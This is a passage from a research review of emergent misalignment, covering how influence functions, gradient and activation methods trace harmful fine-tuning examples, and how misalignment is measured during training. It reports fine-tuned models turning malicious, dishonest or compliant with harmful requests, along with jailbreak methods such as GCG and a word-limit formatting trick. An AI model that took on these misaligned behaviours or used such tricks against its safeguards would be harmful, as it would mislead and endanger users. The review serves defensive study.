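| Fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful | about 45% |
| Fifth that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant hardly changed the results for influence, so shorter training doesn't explain them. On the other two datasets, the gap between removing the most and the least influential fifth was also larger than WildGuard's. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) concludes that better Hessian approximations improve influence scores, but here EK-FAC did only slightly better than plain gradient similarity.

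The ranking matters more when the model trains only on the selected examples. Training on 5% of the data (295 examples) gave misalignment rates from 20% to 60%, depending on the selection. A random 5% gave a slightly higher rate than the full dataset. At 16 examples per batch, 295 examples take only about 19 steps. This is hard to reconcile with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that misalignment emerges late in training, though they used different models and data.

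This also explains why removing the most influential 20% of the examples had so little effect. If 5% of the examples can produce all of the misalignment, the remaining 80% are more than enough to do so. A developer would have to remove nearly all of the bad advice to make the model safe.

Training on 1% of the data in a single pass caused little misalignment. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the usual number of training steps, the most influential 1% recovered most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely raised it above the original level. A small set of the least influential examples is therefore nearly harmless on its own, but the bottom 5% still made the model misaligned.

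To find out whether the ranking works only at its extremes, the team divided the data into ten bins by influence and trained a model on each. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the most influential bin raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points and the least influential lowered it by about 20. The rates for the other bins mostly followed the ranking. WildGuard's bins showed a similar but usually weaker trend.

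EK-FAC was inaccurate in the GPT-2 experiment, but a noisy score can still sort large groups, because many of the errors cancel when each bin contains hundreds of examples.

### The ranking depends on the model

The team repeated the removal test on ten Qwen and Llama models. In every case, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left the model less misaligned than removing the least influential fifth. But the examples in each fifth differed between models.

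The scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between two runs of the same model with different seeds. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. It was not consistently higher for models from the same family than for models from different families. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores.

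An example's effect on misalignment thus depends partly on the model being trained. A developer can't assume that a list of dangerous examples found with one model will apply to another, or that a small model will produce a good list for a large one.

### Training loss as a ranking

The same experiments include the most direct comparison so far between influence and training loss, which measures how well the model fits each example. Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by training loss and, separately, by length, removed increasing shares from the top or bottom of each ranking, and retrained. On all three datasets, the results were close to those of random removal. When the examples were ranked by influence, removing them from the top gave clearly different results from removing them from the bottom.

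The paper calls the measure only "training loss" and doesn't specify which model or checkpoint produced it. Loss before fine-tuning measures how unlikely the bad advice is under the original model, while loss after fine-tuning measures how much of the example the model has failed to learn. The result is evidence against ranking examples by one of these losses, but not necessarily both.

In either case, ranking examples by a single loss value doesn't test whole loss curves. Suppose one example's loss falls from 3.0 to 1.0 during training and another's falls from 1.2 to 1.0. A ranking by final loss treats them as equal, even though the model learned much more about the first. A ranking by starting loss can't show whether either loss fell at all. Neither ranking shows when the model learned an example, whether its loss later rose again, or which other losses fell at the same time.

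A proper test would use the same setup. Recording each example's loss every ten steps would give about 37 points per curve. Researchers could then rank the examples by how much or when their loss fell, remove the top or bottom fifth, and retrain with the same twelve combinations of seeds and orderings. There is still reason to expect a weaker result than for influence, because influence scores use the misaligned answers themselves, and because two examples can have identical loss curves but opposite effects on those answers, as the two-gradient calculation showed.

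One further result suggests that learning dynamics could help rank the examples. After training on only the least influential fifth of the data, the model gave bad answers within the narrow subject just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on everything. The least influential examples therefore also taught the narrow task less well. The influence score may partly measure how well an example teaches the model to give bad advice, and the loss on held-out bad advice would measure this without requiring any misaligned answers. The 100 examples that Paulo and colleagues set aside could be used for this.

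### What makes an example potent

The most and least influential examples look different to a human reader. One of the most influential answers is absurd, telling a mobile developer who wants to move into research to wait for NASA to invite them to lead a team. One of the least influential is merely unhelpful, suggesting a beginner's Excel course to an analyst with nine years of experience who asked for rigorous training in risk analysis.

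Paulo and colleagues tested this impression by having a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, user vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But selecting training examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence, and Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation for what makes an example potent. *Concept Influence* (2026) also finds that some examples in a bad dataset do more damage than others.

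*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure, and when prompts leave more room for a coherent harmful answer. That could explain why safety questions, which ask for advice, produced the most misalignment after training on bad advice. It does less to explain why two answers to similar career questions differ in influence.

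### Training a model against its beliefs

A more promising explanation concerns whether the model believes what it is taught. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They asked a model to make each answer more and more wrong, then sorted the resulting versions into five levels. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might say it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

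Before fine-tuning, they compared the probability the model gave to answers at each level with the probability it gave to the correct answer. The lower the relative probability of the answers, the more misaligned the model became after training on them. In mathematics, the misalignment rate on unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. Within each subject, the correlation between low relative probability and misalignment was above 0.8 on the standard questions, though each correlation rests on only a few datasets. General ability fell little, so the models had not simply broken down.

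After fine-tuning, the models gave wrong answers in their own words but still preferred the true ones in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment. But in these experiments the least believable answers were also the most absurd, so absurdity could be the cause instead.

A second experiment separates the two better. It used 12 facts that the model already knew, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and two datasets that falsified each one. To produce the first dataset, the team told a model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, using the false claim. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it was certain of it. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so only the questions and answers remained. After fine-tuning, they used a probe, a simple classifier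 that reads the model's activations, to score how true each statement appeared to the model:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated statements

A high value means the model still represents the original fact as true, even though it now asserts the opposite. With the fact about Pluto excluded as an outlier, the correlation between surviving belief and misalignment was 0.96 for the first kind of dataset and 0.80 for the second. The first kind caused more misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts.

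Both datasets assert the same falsehood, so its absurdity can't explain this difference. Differences in wording might explain it, because a simple word-counting classifier could tell the datasets apart. The answers in the first dataset came from a model instructed to be wrong, and traces of that may remain in the text. The experiments cover only LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen and Gemma models.

Ordinary filters would not have caught either dataset. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in either, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. Both filters flagged at least 76% of the examples in openly harmful medical and financial datasets. Influence functions could not have screened the data either, because before fine-tuning there are no misaligned answers to trace.

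If disbelief also explains why some bad advice is more potent, it would explain several of the earlier results. Advice that is clearly wrong and very confident is harder to believe than advice that is merely poor. Models also differ in their knowledge, so the most damaging examples would differ between models. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared whole datasets, and nobody has yet shown that the examples within a dataset can be ranked by disbelief.

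Even if disbelief matters, training loss was probably uninformative because an example's loss is an average over all its tokens, and most of them have nothing to do with whether the answer is true. A model gives low probability to an answer it doesn't believe, but this may raise the loss on only one token. For example, if a 20-token answer has a loss of 0.5 on every token except one that the model strongly disbelieves, such as "Madrid", with a loss of 5, the average is 0.725 instead of 0.5. A true answer in slightly unusual wording could easily average 0.8.

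Comparing two answers to the same question would remove much of this noise. For each training example, researchers could subtract the loss on the bad answer from the loss on a good answer with similar wording. A strongly negative result before fine-tuning would mean that the model assigns the bad answer a much lower probability than the good one. Tracking the difference over successive checkpoints would show whether the good answer remains more likely as the model learns to give the bad one. The bad-advice datasets would be a good place to try this. Insecure code would be harder, because a vulnerable function is not a false statement, and a model may assign it a high probability even before fine-tuning.

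## Separating harmful from harmless examples in mixed datasets

Most methods for finding the harmful examples in a mixed dataset compare each training example with a reference, such as a known harmful answer or a trait direction in the model's activations. Methods based on loss curves don't require a reference, which is an advantage for emergent misalignment because good references are often hard to obtain.

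### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Work on these methods began with a simpler problem than emergent misalignment, the loss of safety that ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca can cause. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. Their references were ten harmful requests about illegal activities, each paired once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one. They scored each training example z by

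score(z) = g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

where g(z) is the example's gradient rescaled to length 1, and g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients of the harmful and safe answers. They computed the gradients from only the first ten tokens of each response, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

After fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples from Alpaca, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 66.5% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random examples and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful ones. Many of the selected examples asked for lists or calculations, which a content filter would not flag. Rewriting the responses in 100 random examples as lists raised compliance from 13.0% to 55.5%. Training on lists may make the model more likely to open a response with "1." and therefore less likely to open with a refusal such as "I'm sorry".

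The safe answers were essential to the score. The table shows compliance (%) after training on the 100 highest- or 100 lowest-scoring examples from each dataset.

| References | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 46.6 | 53.1 | 4.9 | 47.9 |
| Harmful and safe answers | 66.5 | 3.8 | 53.3 | 17.5 |

When only harmful answers were used, the examples predicted to be safest did more damage than those predicted to be most dangerous. Contrasting harmful answers with safe ones cancels much of what the two have in common, as it does in the influence scores for bad advice.

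The method requires harmful answers but not an already misaligned model, because anyone can write a harmful request and a compliant answer before training starts. Emergent misalignment is harder to anticipate, since someone checking a dataset of Python code has no obvious reason to use violent advice as the reference.

### Insecure code against secure code

Reddy and colleagues took their reference from two models that were already misaligned: the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B model that Betley's team had fine-tuned on insecure code, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from a replication. They asked each model questions unrelated to code and used Claude to pick out the clearly misaligned answers. They then scored each of the 12,000 code examples by its average gradient similarity to those answers.

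The table shows how well the scores separated insecure from secure code, measured by AUC. Besides the 0.865 and 0.604 mentioned earlier, it includes tests that used one model to compute the gradients of the other's harmful answers, and tests that computed the gradients with the original models, before any training on insecure code.

| Model computing the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC with original model | AUC with misaligned model |
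|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

Scores from the original models barely separated the two kinds of code, even with the harmful answers available, so a developer could not have used them to screen the data before training. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between insecure code and harmful answers appears in the gradients only after the model becomes misaligned. This conclusion fits the Mistral results better than the Qwen results. An original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.590, almost as high as the misaligned 32-billion-parameter one, so fine-tuning seems to have added little for Qwen.

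The 0.247 is also far from chance. The insecure example scored lower in about 75% of pairs, so the ranking was informative but reversed. A developer without labels could not know this and would delete mostly secure code. These scores used harmful answers without subtracting safe ones, the version that failed for He, Xia and Henderson, so subtracting safe answers to the same questions might help.

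The high Mistral score may partly reflect which examples the models had trained on rather than which were harmful. The misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and an example that a model has already fitted tends to have a different gradient from one it has never seen. This difference would disappear in a real mixed dataset, where the model trains on both kinds.

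Testing on insecure examples held out from training would be fairer. Ranking the 12,000 examples by their loss under the misaligned model would also help. The insecure ones should have a lower loss simply because the model trained on them, so if this ranking alone gave an AUC near 0.865, the gradients would have added little. The paper reports neither test.

### Compressed gradients and SafeTulu

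Comparing full gradients would be impractical for a large dataset, since each one has as many entries as the model has weights. Reddy and colleagues simplified a compression method from *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026). Like K-FAC, the method works with the two vectors whose product gives a layer's gradient, but it does so separately for each token. It uses fixed random matrices to shrink each vector to 32 numbers before multiplying them, so it never forms the full gradient. Similarity scores are based on dot products, which random projection preserves on average.

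Adding up the tokens gives a 32-by-32 table for each layer, or 1,024 numbers. The method then approximates the table by one column u multiplied by one row v, which takes only 64 numbers to store. The similarity between two examples is

Σ (u·u′)(v·v′)

summed over the layers. For example, u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) stand for a table with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), while u′ = (2, 0) and v′ = (1, 1) stand for one with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up gives 6 + 2 = 8. The short formula gives the same answer, 2 × 4 = 8, without rebuilding either table.

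LoRIF also includes a correction based on the Hessian, as influence functions do. Reddy and colleagues dropped it because they needed only a ranking. They also computed gradients for only the last four of the model's transformer blocks. Gradient computation starts at the output and works backwards, so stopping after four blocks avoids most of the computation. They chose four by testing how well gradient similarity predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and adding more blocks improved it little. The blocks that work best on this mathematics test may not be the best ones for detecting harmful examples.

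With these savings, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The references were 43,469 unsafe responses from an existing safety dataset. SafeTulu is Tulu 3 without the 20% of examples most similar to these references.

Reddy and colleagues trained four models on SafeTulu and on several alternatives, using three random seeds each. The table shows the success rate (%) of GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request and optimises the string until the model is likely to comply.

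| Training data | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 1B | Olmo 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by the 2024 gradient method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is the relative drop for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The relative drop for Llama 8B is larger (40%), but removing random examples accounts for nearly half of it. SafeTulu did best on all four models, and also against a second attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The models' general abilities changed little.

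Removing more data did not always help. For Llama 1B, attack success was 35.0% after removing 5% of the data, 33.7% after 10% and 30.3% after 20%, but 39.0% after 40%, slightly worse than with no filtering. At 40%, the filter may have started to delete data that was keeping the model safe. Even at 20%, it removed 39% of one subset of adversarial requests and 41% of another, about twice the average rate. One removed example is a refusal to help share illegal pornography. A reference consisting only of unsafe answers will tend to match text on the same subjects, whether or not the response is safe. Subtracting safe answers might protect the refusals, although the 2024 method does this and did worse here overall.

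SafeTulu is a strong result about resistance to attack, but it did not measure emergent misalignment. Its task was also easier because its references closely resembled the behaviour in the test. This may explain why gradients from a small, ordinary model worked for models up to thirteen times larger, whereas the scores for insecure code depended heavily on which model computed them.

### Trait directions and the projection difference

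Activations take less computation to obtain than gradients because they require only a forward pass, in which the model reads the example and computes its predictions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, used them to find harmless-looking data that weakens safety. To find the layer that most affected refusals, they slightly strengthened and weakened each layer of a model and counted how often the model refused. They then ranked training examples by whether their activations at that layer were closer to those of harmful answers or of refusals. Processing the Alpaca dataset took about half an hour. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 examples ranked most dangerous raised its compliance with harmful requests from 3.5% to 39%, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 ranked safest reduced it to zero.

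A trait direction extends this idea to other behaviours. To find one, researchers collect responses that show a trait and responses that don't, and subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first. Chen and colleagues automated the process in a 2025 paper on "persona vectors". Their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait as input, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

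The same paper introduced a way to score training data, the projection difference. For a prompt x with training response y, it is

v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the trait direction, a is the average activation over a response, and y′ is the response the model would give before fine-tuning. A high score means that the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response does. The subtraction matters because training on something the model already does should change it little.

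Two invented examples show the effect, with v = (0.6, 0.8).

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of training response | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Projection of training response on v | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Activation of model's own response | (2, 1) | (3, 3.5) |
| Projection of own response on v | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Projection difference | 3.0 | 0.4 |

A simpler score that uses only the training response would rate the two examples equally, whereas the projection difference identifies A as more likely to change the model.

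*DataShield* applies the projection difference to a "compliance" direction, found by subtracting the activations of refusals from those of harmful answers. To save time, it uses the activation at the last token of the prompt in place of the model's own response. In the paper's test of removing 20% of Alpaca, Llama 3.1's compliance rate on one set of harmful requests was 61.75% without filtering, 52.0% with the 2024 gradient method, 39.5% with the layer-based method and 32.5% with DataShield. The original model's rate was 11.0%.

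The same comparison includes SEAL, which learns to rank examples using the difference in loss between a model trained for both safety and the task and one trained only on the task. After the 20% removal, SEAL left models safer than the 2024 gradient method did in all six combinations of model and dataset, though it was usually worse at picking the 1,000 most dangerous examples. An example's loss can therefore help find harmful data when it can be compared with a second model's loss. But SEAL needs a large set of safe examples, so it lacks the main advantage of loss curves.

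Content classifiers also did better than their reputation suggests. On Dolly, training Llama 3 on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard rated most unsafe raised compliance to 82.5%, compared with 91.0% for DataShield's selection and 37.0% for a random selection. But on Llama 3.1, Llama Guard's selection reached 40.75%, compared with 84.75% for DataShield's. Llama Guard's ratings don't depend on the model being trained, which may be why its usefulness varies so much between models.

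One advantage of trait directions for emergent misalignment is that they can come from the original model, before anyone has seen a misaligned answer. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports evidence that suitable directions already exist in the original model. In the original Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature that the paper labels a "harmful jailbreak persona" produced up to 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on misaligned data.

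Fine-tuning doesn't always move a model along such a direction, though. Nadaf describes Drake and Eberstadt's finding that LoRA training on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model towards a misaligned persona. The movement pointed less towards the persona as the LoRA rank increased, and slightly away from it when all the weights were trained. A projection score depends only on the original model and the data, so it would be the same in every case.

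Someone also has to choose the trait, which is difficult when the harm is unexpected. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) asked machine-learning researchers to look at samples from 64 datasets and predict a behaviour that each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model reached 86% on the same datasets, so a developer might do better to have a model propose the traits. In practice, Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which nobody noticed until after the model's release.

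### Half-harmful datasets

*Concept Influence* compares trait directions with influence functions on emergent misalignment. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues used four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves were extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school math questions. The team scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained with LoRA for one pass, and had a judge model rate the answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy.

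Concept Influence introduces a method of the same name that changes the behaviour φ in the influence-function formula from the loss on a bad answer to the strength of the model's activation along a trait direction while it processes that answer. This should give less weight to incidental features. For a fine-tuned model's violent answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms and tax relief, because the answer happened to mention identity checks and free-speech law. Concept Influence picked out data about criminality, oppression and conspiracy theories.

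The paper also derives the projection difference as an approximation to Concept Influence. The first step leaves out the Hessian, and the second ignores how weight changes from training on one example affect the activations on another. This leaves v·∇_a ℓ, the slope of the training loss along the trait direction. The third step replaces that slope with the difference between the activations of the training response and those of the model's own response. This step is a loose analogy, because the loss measures next-token predictions, not distance between activations. The derivation still shows that the projection difference, though faster, leaves out the effect of one example on another through shared weights, which is how wrong arithmetic could make a model malicious.

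The retraining results mostly fit this account. For Qwen2.5-7B and the evil trait, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful text itself resembles malice. On the mathematics data, projecting only the training response sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. The projection difference worked better but was less reliable than the gradient-based methods.

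A wrong solution to a sum contains nothing that looks evil, so a score based on how evil the text looks has little to detect. He, Xia and Henderson found a similar failure when they ranked correct GSM8K solutions by how closely the activations matched harmful answers. The ranking came out backwards: training on the 100 closest solutions led to 18.3% compliance with harmful requests, and training on the 100 most distant led to 47.3%. When they ranked solutions by gradients instead, the closest 100 led to 53.4% compliance and the most distant 100 to 19.4%.

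The paper's main text describes Concept Influence as better than ordinary influence functions for every dataset and trait, but its appendix reports that the projection difference, which doesn't use gradients, was the best method of all for sycophancy on the opinions and medical data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the simplest projection worked well for the same two datasets, and insecure code caused no misalignment to trace.

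In the insecure-code experiments on Qwen, a small share of the examples did far more damage than others. Training on the full mixture gave an evil score of only about 1, while training on the examples ranked most influential gave a score roughly ten times as high. Paulo and colleagues also found that some examples of bad advice did far more damage than others.

The team also removed data in groups, as a developer might with clusters of loss curves. They formed the groups with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, so each group shared a theme. On the opinions data, removing the groups that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the evil score more than removing the groups that influence functions ranked highest. Groups with a readable theme have an advantage over clusters of loss curves because a person can check whether the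 theme makes sense as a cause.

A final experiment used real data, the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that ranked safest under the simplest projection gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. This is an impressive reduction in data, but it is weaker evidence about harm, because the whole effect is less than two points out of 100 and a model trained on a twentieth of the data would probably stay closer to the original anyway.

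### Harmful data that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the data contained harmful examples because someone had deliberately added them. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a fault that arose by accident. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared two published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from before and after direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which each example contains a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

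Both checkpoints refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier checkpoint still refused, but the later one complied 95% of the time. Adding a formatting instruction to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

To trace the cause, Xiao and Aranguri found 150 prompts on which only the later checkpoint misbehaved. They ran both checkpoints' answers through the earlier model and averaged the differences in activation to get a direction, which they call a probe. For each of the 378,000 training examples, they subtracted the rejected response's activation from the preferred response's. An example scored highly if this difference pointed the same way as the probe. In the top-ranked examples, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

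Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked examples, about 8% of the data, and repeating the training stage reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those examples instead reduced it by 78%, but also slightly reduced mathematics performance. This suggests that many of the preference labels were reversed, like the mislabelled photographs in earlier work on classifiers. The data came from 20 language models, and removing every example that involved the four worst sources reduced the behaviour by 84%. The probe outperformed a language-model judge and a gradient method when removing 30,000 examples, but both outperformed it at the smallest removal size.

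The result shows that tracing can work on a real training run, but this fault was easier to trace than emergent misalignment because the model did what the responsible examples had taught it to do, which was to comply with harmful requests. The method also required a clear description of the fault. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 and sampled 100 answers to each from each checkpoint, both with and without the formatting instruction, for a total of 3.2 million answers.

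Goodfire also tried to find faults without knowing what to look for. They measured the difference between the two checkpoints' answers on a random sample of prompts, compared each difference with those of the training examples, and clustered the results. Two of the clusters contained harmful requests that only the later checkpoint answered. The training examples for one cluster taught compliance, and those for the other taught refusal. Loss curves might well group these examples together because they share a subject, but the sign of the activation difference separates them. Goodfire does not claim that clustering alone would have rediscovered the original fault, and the method still requires the trained model.

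### Running times

The table converts the published running times to seconds per 1,000 examples. The figures for compressed gradients and the two OLMo 2 methods are in GPU-seconds on H100s. The others come from *Concept Influence* and exclude the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Parameters in scoring model | Needed beforehand | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed gradients (Tulu 3) | 0.6 billion | Harmful answers | 31 |
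| Projection of training response | 7 or 8 billion | A named trait | 57 |
| Probe (OLMo 2) | 7 billion | A known fault and the trained model | 114 |
| Projection difference | 7 or 8 billion | A named trait | 142 |
| Influence functions | 7 or 8 billion | The trained model and its bad answers | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 7 or 8 billion | A named trait, the trained model and its bad answers | 1,170 |
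| Gradient method (OLMo 2) | 7 billion | A known fault and harmful answers | 1,219 |

For models of similar size, the gradient methods took roughly ten times as long as the activation methods. The size of the scoring model matters at least as much, since using compressed gradients from a very small model was the fastest method. A small model worked for SafeTulu, but the results on insecure code give little reason to expect one to work for emergent misalignment. The times exclude most of the work of finding references, which for the OLMo 2 probe included generating and grading those 3.2 million answers.

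Loss curves avoid that work, but recording them still takes compute. Measuring an example's loss takes one forward pass, as does projecting its training response, so 1,000 examples should take a 7-billion-parameter model about a minute per checkpoint. Twelve checkpoints, as in SmallToLarge, would take about eleven minutes, over half as long as influence functions take. Recording each loss when the example comes up in training would add almost no compute. But training made only one pass through the half-harmful datasets, which gives one loss per example instead of a curve.

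## Testing checkpoints and finished models

Influence functions and most gradient methods start from misaligned answers, which someone has to find by questioning the model. Developers usually do this once, after training. Testing saved checkpoints as well can show when the misbehaviour began, which might narrow the search to the examples the model had trained on by then.

### The sampling error of a misalignment rate

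*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a typical setup for post hoc evaluation. The model answers eight questions 50 times each, with some randomness in its word choice, giving 400 answers to judge. Repetition is necessary because a model that misbehaves 2% of the time will usually answer well when asked once.

Suppose 8 of the 400 answers are misaligned, which is a rate of 2%. The standard error is

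√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval suited to small rates (Wilson's method) runs from 1.0% to 3.9%. A clean result is also less reassuring than it looks. A model with a true rate of 0.7% would give no misaligned answers in 400 about 6% of the time.

This calculation treats the answers as independent, but they come from only eight questions. If all eight misaligned answers answered the same question, the rate would be 16% on that question and zero on the other seven. The standard error across questions would be 2.0 percentage points, nearly three times as large. Asking the same eight questions more often would not reduce this error much, because it comes from the choice of questions.

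Small differences between models are even harder to measure. Telling a 2% rate from a 3% rate, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 3,800 independent answers from each model. This is a serious obstacle for retraining tests that remove only a few examples.

### Questions, judges and cost

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o. On the question asking for the model's wish, the model trained on insecure code scored 32.1 points lower on alignment than the one trained on secure code. On the question in which a user complains about her husband, the gap was 2.1 points. Across all eight questions, 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, compared with 20% in the original experiment.

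The choice of judge can affect the measured misalignment rate as much as the choice of questions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model did the judging and whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless data. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological text. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence of harmful data unless a comparable harmless dataset produces a lower one.

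A single rate can also miss a change in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. They measured each behaviour's shift as the fraction of the distance it moved from its original frequency towards 100%, so a rise in deception from 50% to 65% is a shift of 0.30. Models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but their shift in discrimination was 0.18. Across all 104 fine-tuned models, the eight-question rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift, so it is a reasonable guide to the overall amount of change. It is less useful for identifying which behaviours changed, because in 68% of the pairs of models with identical rates, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

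Better coverage takes more compute. Domingues and colleagues generated ten answers to each open-ended prompt and had two models judge them. Because their compute was limited, they did only one training run per combination of model and dataset.

Testing with more questions may still miss misalignment that depends on particular cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 6,000 recipes, of which 10 to 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. Mixing in the harmless recipes suppressed misalignment on ordinary questions, but the misalignment reappeared when questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes. Someone who didn't already suspect the fish recipes would have little reason to include such cues.

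Even a perfectly measured rate describes the whole dataset, not individual examples. Measuring the rate repeatedly during training at least shows when it changes. In another paper titled *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally for studying models during training, on the grounds that little can be learned from finished models about why a behaviour emerged.

### When misalignment appears in a run

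Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples in batches of 128, or about 43 steps. At regular checkpoints, the model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

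They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard with both random seeds. Three other models met it with one seed. Misalignment generally increased with size. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and their most susceptible had 14 billion.

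For each misaligned run, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. They then measured how much of the narrow skill, writing insecure code, the model had learned by that point.

| Model and run | Last safe step (of 40) | Share of task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100.0% |
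| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided measurable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. The misalignment came late mainly in comparison with learning the task, although Schreiber and Goldstein describe it as emerging late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe at step 8, after about 1,000 examples, but its alignment then deteriorated sharply with four fifths of the run left.

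"Safe" here means only that the test found no significant difference, and a test on 720 completions can miss a small one. Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes also makes it more likely that the chosen checkpoint passed by chance. A developer would have to decide when to stop without having seen the rest of the run, and train a secure-code version for comparison.

The choice of judge adds some uncertainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly the same scores when it judged the same completions again, but its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini was only moderate (0.63, where 1 is perfect). The two judges scored 100 completions chosen to cover a balanced range of scores, so this check doesn't show whether a different judge would have classified the same models as misaligned.

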